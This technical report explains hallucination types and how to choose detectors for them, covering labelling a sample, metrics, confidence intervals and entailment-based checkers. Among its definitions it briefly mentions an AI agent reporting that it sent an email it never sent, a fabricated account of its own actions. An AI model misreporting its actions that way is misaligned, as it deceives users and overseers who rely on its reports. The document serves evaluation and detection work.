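# Choosing hallucination detection methods by hallucination type

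## Three types of hallucination and the evidence each is judged against

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from patterns it learned in a very large body of text. The result nearly always reads well, but it is sometimes wrong or unsupported. For example, a summary may give a date that appears nowhere in the article, or a legal brief may cite a case that no court ever heard. Researchers call this hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to computer vision, where it was first used favourably for software that filled in or sharpened parts of a picture.

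Hallucination detection is the automatic search for such statements. A detector takes an answer, usually with some evidence to check it against, and returns a verdict or a score. Some detectors get only the text the model was answering from, others can search the web or a register, and a few get only more answers from the same model. They therefore catch different errors, and anyone choosing between them first has to know which errors matter.

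### Claims, sources and two kinds of agreement

A claim is a statement in an answer that a reader could check on its own, and a single sentence often contains several. The source is the text a system receives as the basis for its answer, such as an article to summarise or the passages it fetches for a question in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

An answer is faithful if it agrees with its source and factual if it agrees with the world. It can't be both on a point that the source gets wrong. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a document that gives the title of the album *1989* as "1988". An answer that repeats "1988" is faithful to the document but false, and correcting the title would make the answer unfaithful.

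Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, generalize this by classifying a claim as supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to some body of evidence, which may be the source or knowledge of the world as of a given date. The same claim can be classified differently depending on which is used, so we can't say whether it is a hallucination without specifying the evidence.

The three types follow from this.

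- An intrinsic hallucination is a claim that contradicts the source.
- An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts, whether or not it is true.
- A fabrication is a reference, person, event, software package or action that the answer presents as real and that does not exist. An AI agent that reports sending an email it never sent has fabricated an action.

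Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations are judged against a source, so neither term applies without one, and no claim can be both. Fabrication is judged against the world, so a fabrication can also be intrinsic, extrinsic, or neither. An invented reference is usually missing from the source too, which makes it extrinsic. But if the source cites an article that does not exist and the answer repeats the citation, the answer is faithful to the source and still contains a fabrication.

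### One answer about a bridge

Suppose that a system receives this source:

> The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened on 19 March 1932 after about eight years of construction.

A user asks about the bridge, and the system answers:

> The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1932. It took eighteen years to build and joins Dawes Point and Milsons Point. Gustave Eiffel designed it, according to a 2014 article in the *Journal of Harbour Engineering*.

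The article and the journal are both made up for the example. The answer contains five claims.

| Claim | Relation to the source | True? | Type | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in March 1932 | Supported | Yes | None | The source |
| It took eighteen years to build | Contradicted | No | Intrinsic | The source |
| It joins Dawes Point and Milsons Point | Neither | Yes | Extrinsic | The source, to show that support is missing; an outside reference, to show that the claim is true |
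| Gustave Eiffel designed it | Neither | No | Extrinsic | The source, to show that support is missing; an outside reference, to show that the claim is false |
| A 2014 journal article names Eiffel as the designer | Neither | No, there is no such article | Fabrication, and also extrinsic | An index of journals and articles |

The last three claims can be told apart only with evidence from outside the source. According to Museums of History NSW's *Sydney Harbour Bridge guide*, the New South Wales parliament passed an Act in 1922 for a bridge connecting Dawes Point with Milsons Point, so the third claim is true. The National Museum of Australia's *Sydney Harbour Bridge opens* attributes the design to the English firm Dorman Long, whose consulting engineer Ralph Freeman oversaw the detail, so the claim about Eiffel is false. Neither page shows whether the journal article exists, because a history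 of the bridge could leave out a real article.

The building time raises a further difficulty because it depends on when the count starts. The source's "about eight years" fits a count from March 1924, when Dorman Long won the contract. The National Museum of Australia counts nine years of construction, and workers turned the first sod in July 1923. Eighteen years is wrong from either date, but an answer of "nine years" would conflict with the source and still agree with the museum.

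### Extrinsic claims that happen to be true

The definition of an extrinsic hallucination deliberately ignores whether the claim is true, so some readers will find it odd to call the Dawes Point claim a hallucination. The best early data come from Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They took 500 BBC articles, each with one-sentence summaries by four systems and by the journalist, and had three trained annotators mark every part of a summary that the article did not support. In the most faithful of the four systems, 64.1% of summaries contained an extrinsic hallucination on which all three annotators agreed, and 16.9% contained an intrinsic one. Of the journalists' summaries, 73.1% contained an extrinsic hallucination, but only 7.4% contained an intrinsic one. The journalists were presumably adding things they knew about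 the story that the body of the article left out, rather than making things up.

In a second round, annotators with access to Wikipedia and Google judged whether the unsupported summaries were true, and they found that over 90% of the same system's hallucinations were false. That figure is a poor guide to current systems because it comes from small models from 2020. Current models have learned far more about the world, so a larger share of what they add is probably true.

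Whether a true addition counts as an error depends on the task. Maynez and colleagues argue for accepting it in summaries if it fits both the document and the background facts. Ji and colleagues report that most of the literature treats extrinsic content with caution because nobody can verify it from the source. They also report that tolerance is very low in summarisation and higher in open conversation, where users also want to be engaged. A system meant to answer only from a company's manuals has to treat the Dawes Point claim as an error, but a travel assistant probably does not.

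### The same words with other meanings

Papers on detection do not all use these terms the same way, and the differences can mislead a reader who compares results.

Maynez and colleagues define both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations by the source document, but their test is looser than contradiction. A hallucination is intrinsic if it misrepresents terms or concepts from the document, and extrinsic if it ignores the document. One of their systems called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", which the article neither confirms nor explicitly denies, and they class this as intrinsic. Another system changed the politician Zac Goldsmith's name to "Nigel Goldsmith", and they class "Nigel" as extrinsic because the name isn't in the article. By that test, "eighteen years" is a borderline case because the source gives a building time but not the number eighteen. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021),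 in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, made a sharper distinction. An intrinsic error is "contradicted" by the source and an extrinsic one is "neutral" to it, which are also two of the three labels that an entailment model (a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another) can return. Ji and colleagues make the same distinction.

A second tradition replaces the pair with failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) divide hallucinations this way in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* because, they argue, such models mostly answer open questions and mostly go wrong on facts. An answer can be unfaithful to the source, to the user's instruction or to its own earlier reasoning. Factuality failures are either factual contradictions or factual fabrications. The Eiffel claim would be a contradiction,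 since the engineer and the bridge are both real and only the link between them is wrong.

Their "factual fabrication" is much wider than fabrication as defined above, because it covers any claim that established knowledge cannot verify. One of their examples, an answer claiming that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", is also a fabrication in the narrow sense, because the animal never existed. But they also include the claim that the tower is widely recognised as having sparked the global green architecture movement. This exaggerates something about real things, so checking that they exist would not expose the error. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the wide sense, applying the label to any response that appears factual but that known evidence cannot verify.

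The third usage is the easiest to misread because it keeps the old terms but changes what they refer to. In *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Three of them had worked on the 2022 survey. They changed the definition because people now often question a model without giving it a source, and because they wanted a standard internal to the model, since the truth about the world can be hard to establish and is sometimes controversial. Under this definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date but has not hallucinated if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games. A model has hallucinated if it describes the stock of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

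This is a defensible way to compare models, but it is much less useful to someone running a system, who cannot search the training data and whose users will not care why the answer about the Olympics was wrong. Even Bang and colleagues have to use Wikipedia as a substitute for the training data, building test questions from it on the assumption that most advanced models trained on it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines extrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict "the training data or external reality", but the Tokyo answer is a hallucination by one of these standards and not by the other.

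Bang and colleagues also widen the definition of intrinsic hallucination to include content that the input merely fails to support. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) follows them, so it counts an invented detail that is missing from the passage as intrinsic. One of its tests for intrinsic hallucination is SQuAD v2, a collection of passages with questions, half of which can't be answered from the passage. Under the source-based definition, an invented answer to such a question is usually extrinsic. When the paper reports that a detector does badly on intrinsic hallucinations, the result is therefore partly about unsupported claims like the one on Eiffel, and may not fully apply to contradictions like "eighteen years".

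RAGTruth, a widely used set of annotated RAG answers, is a similar case. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses it to represent intrinsic hallucination. But Belikova and Rykov list its labels as covering both conflict with the passage and "baseless information", which is extrinsic by the source-based test.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) treats all of these as one definition with different settings. Each usage picks a reference "world" to judge the output by, and a policy for which reference prevails when two conflict. The paper asks evaluators to state both choices. From here on, this report judges intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations against the source, and only intrinsic ones contradict it. Fabrication is used in the narrow sense of something that does not exist. These definitions are preferable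 in practice because a team running a system has the source and can often look up whether a thing exists.

### How to measure a detector

Suppose people label 1,000 claims and find 100 hallucinations, and a detector then flags 170 of the same claims.

| | Hallucinated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Six measures recur in the literature:

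- Recall is the share of real hallucinations that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of sound claims that it flags: 90 of 900, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged claims that are real hallucinations: 80 of 170, or 47%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall): here 0.59.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound claims that the detector leaves alone: (80% + 90%) ÷ 2, or 85%.
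- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound claim: 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

AUROC cannot be calculated from the table because it requires the detector's raw scores. It measures how well those scores rank claims over all possible thresholds, but a team still has to pick one threshold and accept the resulting recall and false alarms. The list omits plain accuracy because a detector can have high accuracy without flagging anything. Such a detector would be right on 900 of these 1,000 claims, slightly more than the 890 for the detector in the table, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

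Precision and F1 also depend on how common hallucinations are. If the same detector, with the same recall and false-positive rate, were run on 1,000 claims containing only 10 hallucinations, it would catch 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 47% to about 7%. Precision measured on a test set where half the answers are hallucinated therefore doesn't predict the detector's precision on a system that rarely hallucinates.

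A single recall figure can hide a detector's complete failure on one type of hallucination. If 80 of the 100 hallucinations were extrinsic and 20 intrinsic, a detector could reach 80% recall by catching every unsupported addition and missing every contradiction. The labels also depend on whether the system may add true claims that are missing from its source. Flagging the Dawes Point claim is a true positive for the system that must stick to its manuals and a false positive for the travel assistant.

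### Evidence sets the limit

A detector can catch only what its evidence can reveal. A check against the bridge source can expose "eighteen years". It can also show that the source contains nothing about Dawes Point, Eiffel or the journal article, but it can't determine which of those three claims are true, no matter how good the model is. A museum's history of the bridge settles the first two. Checking the article requires an existence lookup, which is a search of an index where a real article would appear.

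Some detectors use no outside evidence and instead check whether a model's repeated answers agree. Belikova and Rykov call such consistency "only an indirect proxy for factual support". A model that named Eiffel every time would pass this check. Detectors that do use evidence can also miss an error when the evidence is wrong. If the source had given eighteen years, a perfect faithfulness check would have approved the claim.

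## Labelling a sample of the system's own answers

Hallucination rates differ so widely between systems that a published figure can't replace a measurement. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports hallucinations in 4.4% of GPT-4's answers and 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's. The mix of types varies too. Anyone choosing a detector should therefore start by having people label a sample of their own system's answers, in five steps:

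1. Draw answers at random from real use, and save each one with its question and the exact source text that the system saw.
2. Split each answer into claims and label every claim against the source.
3. Check the unsupported claims against outside evidence and record separately whether each is true.
4. Have at least two people label independently, and measure how well they agree.
5. Count the answers that contain each type, and put a confidence interval around each rate.

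### Drawing the sample

Every answer needs the same chance of being selected. A sample built from user complaints or from a detector's flags will overstate the hallucination rate and leave out the errors that users and the detector both miss.

Benchmark builders often break this rule for good reasons. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers that three models gave to questions with source passages attached (*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, 2026). To save their annotators' time, they kept questions on which one model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer, which raised the share of hallucinated answers to about 35%. A team can enrich a sample in the same way to collect examples of a rare type, but must leave those examples out when calculating the rate.

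The hallucination rate also varies with the kind of question. In TRIVIA+, it ranged from 14.4% on questions about COVID papers to 50.0% on questions from DROP, a dataset that requires reasoning over the details of a paragraph. If a system handles several kinds of question, the labelled set needs a random sample of each, weighted by its share of real traffic.

### Choosing the unit

Annotators can label whole answers, sentences, claims or spans (exact stretches of text). Labelling whole answers is quickest, but people who give one verdict on a long text tend to forgive a single error in it. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models judge each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, where each summary had one human label. Under a strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. On two of the benchmarks, the human labels tracked the average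 of the sentence verdicts more closely than they tracked this rule, with all five models. On the other two, the same held for three of the five models. A person then reviewed 78 of the sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, across the four benchmarks, and found that 61 were unfaithful.

Sentence labels avoid much of this problem, but one sentence can contain two types of error. "It took eighteen years to build and joins Dawes Point and Milsons Point" contains an intrinsic hallucination and an extrinsic one. Chen and colleagues told their annotators to prefer "contradicted" when several labels seemed to fit equally well, and under that rule the extrinsic claim about Dawes Point would not be counted. Labelling each claim separately records both errors. The number of claims depends on how finely someone splits the answer, so a team should choose its splitting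 rule before labelling and use the same rule when it tests detectors.

Labelling hallucinated spans gives the most detail but the least stable scores. Belikova and Rykov used 154 answers that several people had labelled this way, and scored each person's spans against the majority of the others. The average F1 was 0.653 when they counted overlapping characters, but 0.288 when they required identical boundaries. In another of their examples, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference labels and the metric use characters, words, names or sentences.

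For choosing a detector, claims are usually the best unit to label, though labelling whole sentences is a reasonable way to save effort. Either kind of label is easy to convert into a verdict on the whole answer, which can't be converted back into labels for its parts.

### Two labels for each claim

The first label records how the claim relates to the source. Chen and colleagues used four options: supported, contradicted, not mentioned, and supplementary, which covers remarks such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article". Labelling "contradicted" and "not mentioned" separately adds little work, and nobody can recover the distinction later from a yes/no label.

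The second label records whether an unsupported claim is true. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combines both labels in a single decision tree for VeriGray, a benchmark of 2,044 summary sentences. One article said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had collected his sixth green jacket, and its summary said that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader has to know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket to see the connection. Ding and colleagues call such sentences "out-dependent" and required annotators to cite a reliable web page for each one. About 9% of the sentences fell into this class. Without this class, annotators who follow golf would probably have marked the Nicklaus sentence as supported, and others would not.

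If a claim names a reference, person, software package or completed action, the annotator should also record whether it exists. In the bridge answer, the Dawes Point claim is labelled "not mentioned, true", the Eiffel claim "not mentioned, false", and the journal article "not mentioned, does not exist".

Recording both labels lets a team score answers for faithfulness or for factual correctness, whichever its product needs. Confusing the two can ruin a set of labels. For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, and language models then labelled the same answers. Given a faithfulness-style prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 answers by one model that the human annotator had judged sound. When told that a claim missing from the reference is not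 necessarily wrong, GPT-5.4 flagged 40. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 under the first prompt and 24 under the second, so a more capable model does not necessarily infer the intended standard. Human annotators presumably need the same instruction.

### Annotators and agreement

People make many mistakes when labelling answers. Chen and colleagues trained 18 fluent English speakers in two rounds, with detailed feedback. After that, an individual annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The researchers attribute the errors to the long sources, which averaged 9,300 characters and ran to as many as 94,000.

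Chen and colleagues collected more votes to deal with this. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence, two more joined if they disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. The team then removed the weakest annotators, using a statistical model that estimates each person's error rate from the pattern of agreement, and assigned three annotators to each remaining answer. If errors were independent and the label were a simple yes or no, a majority vote among three people who are each right 77% of the time would be right about 87% of the time. Several people tend to get the same difficult cases wrong, so the real gain is probably smaller.

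Raw agreement looks flattering when hallucinations are rare. Suppose two annotators each flag 12 of 300 answers, and 8 of those are the same. They agree on 292 answers, or 97%, but two people who each flagged 12 at random would already agree on about 92%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.973 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923) ≈ 0.65

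A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Valjakka and colleagues reached 0.808 with short reference answers. Chen and colleagues reached only 0.46 on TRIVIA+, using Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators.

Low agreement between annotators often means that the guidelines leave some cases unresolved. The TRIVIA+ guidelines resolve several such cases with examples. If an article mentions only "Docter" and the answer calls him Pixar's chief creative officer, annotators label the title "not mentioned", even though anyone could look it up.

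Even careful labels need checking. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RT4CHART* that when two reviewers independently re-annotated 408 RAGTruth answers, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Language models can help find what people missed, but they can't decide which labels are correct. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), three LLM judges flagged 74%, 78% and 98% of 176 answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as clean. Some of those flags are probably real errors, and some surely come from excessive strictness. Ding and colleagues made sensible use of such disagreements by running five models over most of their finished labels and having people review every case where any model differed.

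### A confidence interval for 12 in 300

Suppose the labels are final and 12 of the 300 answers contain a fabricated reference. The observed rate is 4.0%, but another random sample of 300 would probably give a slightly different number. The usual textbook 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.8% to 6.2%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against it for samples under a few hundred. In their simulations with 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

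They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which moves the estimate slightly towards 50%. With p = 0.04, n = 300 and z = 1.96:

- Centre: (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 0.0464 ÷ 1.0128 = 4.6%
- Half-width: z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) = 1.935 × 0.01178 = 2.3 percentage points

The interval runs from 2.3% to 6.9%, so the highest plausible rate is three times the lowest. The sample is large enough to show that fabricated references are a real problem for this system, but too small to show that a new prompt has cut them from 4% to 3%. Finding 48 in 1,200 would narrow the interval to between 3.0% and 5.3%. If a team found none in 300, the textbook formula would give an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval would still allow a rate of up to 1.3%.

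These figures count answers because claims from the same answer are not independent. One bad passage can make several of them wrong. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction for this clustering gives unreliable confidence intervals in small samples.

A cheaper way to enlarge the sample is to have a language model label thousands of answers and use the human labels to correct its count. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that, applied to hallucinations, reads:

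true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

The detector in the first section flagged 17% of claims, with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. The formula gives (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 10%, which is the true share. When hallucinations are rare, the result is sensitive to errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the true share were 4% and the team believed the false-positive rate was 8% instead of 10%, the formula would return 6.7%. Skipping the correction is still worse. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a judge in "substantial agreement" with human raters whose uncorrected scores produced a significant finding that was entirely false.

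### Why published scores are no substitute

Labelling a sample is worthwhile even when one detector has the best published score. Belikova and Rykov argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together, and depends on the unit, the labels available to annotators, and the origin of the errors. Natural errors arise when a model does its ordinary task. Semi-natural errors arise when researchers make that task harder, for example by withholding the passage a question depends on. Researchers insert synthetic errors themselves or prompt a model to write them.

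Chen and colleagues tested six detectors on HaluEval, whose hallucinations come from prompting GPT-3.5 to write wrong answers, and on three collections of natural errors. Two detectors were versions of SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other answers to the same question. Three were LLM judges using Claude 3.5 Sonnet: one with a plain prompt, one with three examples added, and one with an automatically improved prompt. The sixth was a small model, Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on labelled answers. The table gives F1 scores. Its last two columns cover the shortest and longest sources in TRIVIA+.

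| Detector | HaluEval (synthetic) | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ | TRIVIA+, under 1,000 characters | TRIVIA+, over 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.870 | 0.342 | 0.664 | 0.614 | 0.700 | 0.506 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.675 | 0.739 | 0.508 |
| LLM judge, plain prompt | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.694 | 0.712 | 0.621 |
| LLM judge, three examples | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.646 | 0.692 | 0.711 | 0.594 |
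| LLM judge, improved prompt | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.701 | 0.535 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | – | 0.663 | 0.725 | 0.504 |

The fine-tuned model was almost perfect on synthetic errors but mediocre on natural ones, scoring 0.66 to 0.67. Those figures may be too high, because Chen and colleagues chose the model's threshold on the test data. When they plotted the texts by similarity, HaluEval's prompted errors were separate from its sound answers, while natural errors were mixed in with the sound answers in their own data. The model had probably learned to recognize deliberately wrong answers.

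Part of the gap in the table arises because half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, which raises F1 for any detector. AUROC does not depend on that share. The plain judge's AUROC was 0.815 on HaluEval, 0.825 on RAGTruth and 0.766 on TRIVIA+, so synthetic errors gave it little advantage. The fine-tuned model's AUROC fell from 0.999 on HaluEval to 0.871 on RAGTruth and 0.777 on TRIVIA+. SelfCheckGPT's also fell sharply, from about 0.91 on HaluEval to 0.58 on RAGTruth, although it had not been trained on HaluEval.

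Synthetic errors are still useful. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) defends them because natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to annotate, whereas the location of an inserted error is already known. They can also work as training data. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a detector trained only on errors inserted into peer reviews found all 20 natural hallucinations in a separate set of 1,161 real reviews. But with only 20 cases, its true recall could still be 84%, and its false-positive rate was 22.1%, or about 250 false alarms. A team can reasonably insert errors to test for a type that is too rare in its sample, as long as it measures false alarms on real answers.

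Every detector had a lower F1 on sources above 5,000 characters, by between 0.09 and 0.23, but part of that drop may come from hallucinations being rarer there. They appeared in 27.8% of answers, against 40.0% for the shortest sources. If the test portion had the same rates, a judge with constant recall and a constant false-positive rate would lose about 0.09 of F1 from the lower rate alone, which is as much as the plain judge lost. The fine-tuned model lost 0.22, so it does seem to struggle with long sources.

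The mix of types can also make a benchmark unrepresentative. The detection rates that Chen and colleagues report by type imply that TRIVIA+'s test set has 197 contradicted answers and only 27 whose worst fault is an unsupported claim. In VeriGray, by contrast, about 3% of sentences contradict the document and about 21% say something that the document alone does not support. A detector that is good at catching contradictions but poor at catching unsupported additions would look much better on TRIVIA+ than on VeriGray.

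Finally, a detector's score depends on where the test labels come from. Chen and colleagues rescored their detectors against labels from a language model, which were right 74.9% of the time. The F1 of the judge with three examples rose from 0.692 against the human labels to 0.929 against the model's. The judge with the improved prompt rose from 0.670 to 0.912, but the fine-tuned model rose only from 0.663 to 0.708. The two judges gained most because they used variants of the prompt that had produced the labels, so they shared many of the labeller's mistakes. Randomly flipping 15% of the human labels instead lowered the first judge's F1 to 0.613. A team that uses a language model to label its test set therefore risks choosing the detector that most resembles the labeller.

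## Checking claims against the source with entailment models

Many of the detectors that need the least compute rely on natural language inference (NLI), also called textual entailment. An NLI model takes two texts, the premise and the hypothesis, and returns the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true too), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). These three probabilities add up to 1. The model learns to estimate them from large collections of sentence pairs that people have labelled.

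We can use such a model to detect hallucinations by making the source the premise and a claim the hypothesis. For the bridge answer, the output might look like this, with probabilities invented for illustration.

| Claim | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in March 1932 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| The bridge took eighteen years to build | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
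| The bridge joins Dawes Point and Milsons Point | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Gustave Eiffel designed the bridge | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| A 2014 journal article names Eiffel as the designer | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

### From sentence pairs to a verdict

The obvious approach is to use the whole source as the premise and the whole answer as the hypothesis, but it works badly. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, cite earlier work in which off-the-shelf NLI models judged summaries this way and were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. In one of their own examples, a model gives a probability of 0.91 that an article entails a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supports the third sentence. NLI models had learned mostly from pairs of single sentences, so Laban and colleagues split both texts before scoring them:

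1. Split the source into M blocks and the answer into N blocks, normally sentences.
2. Run the NLI model on every pair, with source block i as the premise and answer block j as the hypothesis, and record the entailment probability E(i, j).
3. For each answer block, keep the highest of its M probabilities, because one supporting sentence is enough.
4. Combine the N results into one score.
5. Flag the answer if the score is below a threshold.

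The simpler of their two methods, SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot"), needs no further training and averages the highest probabilities:

score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

In the example above, the three summary sentences have maxima of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the score is 0.67.

The bridge source is a single sentence, so there is nothing to choose between in step 3. If each claim is a block, the score is (0.97 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01) ÷ 5 = 0.21, and a threshold of 0.5 flags the answer. But an average can hide one error in a long answer. If "eighteen years" were the only bad claim among ten and the other nine each scored 0.97, the average would be 0.88 and the answer would pass. A team that cares about single errors should apply the threshold to each claim instead.

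SummaC-ZS also depends heavily on one number per sentence, and that number may be a mistake by the NLI model. The second method, SummaC-Conv (for "convolution"), uses all M probabilities. It sorts them into H bins of equal width, counts how many fall into each, and takes a weighted sum of the counts:

score of answer block j = Σₖ wₖ × h(j, k)

Here h(j, k) is the number of source blocks whose entailment probability for answer block j falls in bin k, and wₖ is a learned weight. The first summary sentence in the example has probabilities of 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00, so with five bins its counts are 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1. Laban and colleagues used 50 bins and learned the weights from 10,000 synthetic examples. As before, the answer's score is the average of its blocks' scores.

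On six collections of labelled summaries, an NLI model given whole texts had an average balanced accuracy of 61.3%, against 72.1% for SummaC-ZS and 74.4% for SummaC-Conv. However, the benefit of splitting the source and summary into sentences depended on the NLI model's training. With a model trained on MNLI, a standard collection, splitting raised the zero-shot score from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on VitaminC, which contains closely related pairs with different labels, the score was 72.1% with or without splitting.

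### Better training data and longer inputs

Later checkers changed both the training data and the amount of source text in each comparison. Zha and colleagues trained AlignScore, released in 2023, on about 4.7 million examples. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) reports that these examples came from seven tasks, including question answering, paraphrase detection and fact verification, and that each was converted into a context, a claim and a label. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it can check a claim against several sentences at once. Like SummaC-ZS, it then takes the highest chunk score for each answer sentence and averages those scores.

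In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) used far less data but made it harder. They argued that existing checkers struggled when one sentence contained several facts, or when the evidence for a fact was spread over several sentences. They had GPT-3.5 split a claim into facts, and GPT-4 write two sentences per fact that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all of these sentences, and other documents that each left out one sentence and so removed part of the claim's support. In a second procedure, they deleted sentences from real documents. Since the same claim appears as both supported and unsupported, a model can't learn to classify it without using the document.

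Tang and colleagues made about 14,000 of these examples. Further training on them raised AlignScore's average balanced accuracy from 70.4% to 72.7%. Their best model, MiniCheck-FT5, was also trained on 21,000 ordinary NLI examples and reached 74.7%, close to the 75.3% reached by the early 2024 version of GPT-4.

Those averages come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that the same researchers assembled from existing datasets. Each item has a source, a claim and a human label of "supported" or "unsupported", and the overall score is the average of each dataset's balanced accuracy. The original version had ten datasets. The maintainers later added RAGTruth, which brought the test set to 29,320 claims, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*.

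The table below separates the two versions because RAGTruth is easier than most of the other datasets and raises the average. The Qwen3-32B scores come from *HalluGuard* (2025), and the 2026 scores come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). The ten-dataset averages for these later models are calculated from their scores on each dataset.

| Checker | Year of result | Parameters | Original ten datasets | All eleven |
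|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 2024 | 60 million | 67.9% | – |
| AlignScore | 2024 | 355 million | 70.4% | – |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 2024 | 770 million | 74.7% | – |
| Qwen3-32B (general-purpose) | 2025 | 32 billion | 76.7% | 77.6% |
| nimble-v4 | 2026 | 9 billion | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Clef | 2026 | 27 billion | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 27 billion | 78.4% | 79.5% |

The three 2026 models are "decision models", which return probabilities for closed questions instead of generating text. They are better than MiniCheck-FT5, but nimble-v4 scores only two points higher and is over ten times as large. A team that has to check every sentence on modest hardware could reasonably start with MiniCheck-FT5.

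Gaps of a point or less between the top systems mean very little. Hobbs and Hinson's commercial system, which combines three models, scored 79.51% across all eleven datasets, against 79.45% for nimble-v4-max. Its 95% confidence interval, 78.5% to 80.5%, includes the scores of the second- and third-placed systems.

Systems with similar average scores can also make different errors. Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial decision models separately, and each accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 66% of unsupported ones. The combined system accepted 82% and caught 77%. A team that worries more about missed hallucinations than false alarms would prefer the combined system, even if the averages were equal.

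### Models that mark unsupported words

Span detectors show which words in a claim are wrong, which a claim-level verdict does not, by giving each token in the answer its own probability of being unsupported. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) is a widely used example built on ModernBERT, an encoder, which reads a whole text at once and classifies it instead of writing more. The input is the source, question and answer joined together, up to 4,096 tokens. LettuceDetect marks each answer token whose probability is above 0.5 and merges neighbouring marked tokens into a span. In the bridge answer, it should ideally mark "eighteen" but not "years to build".

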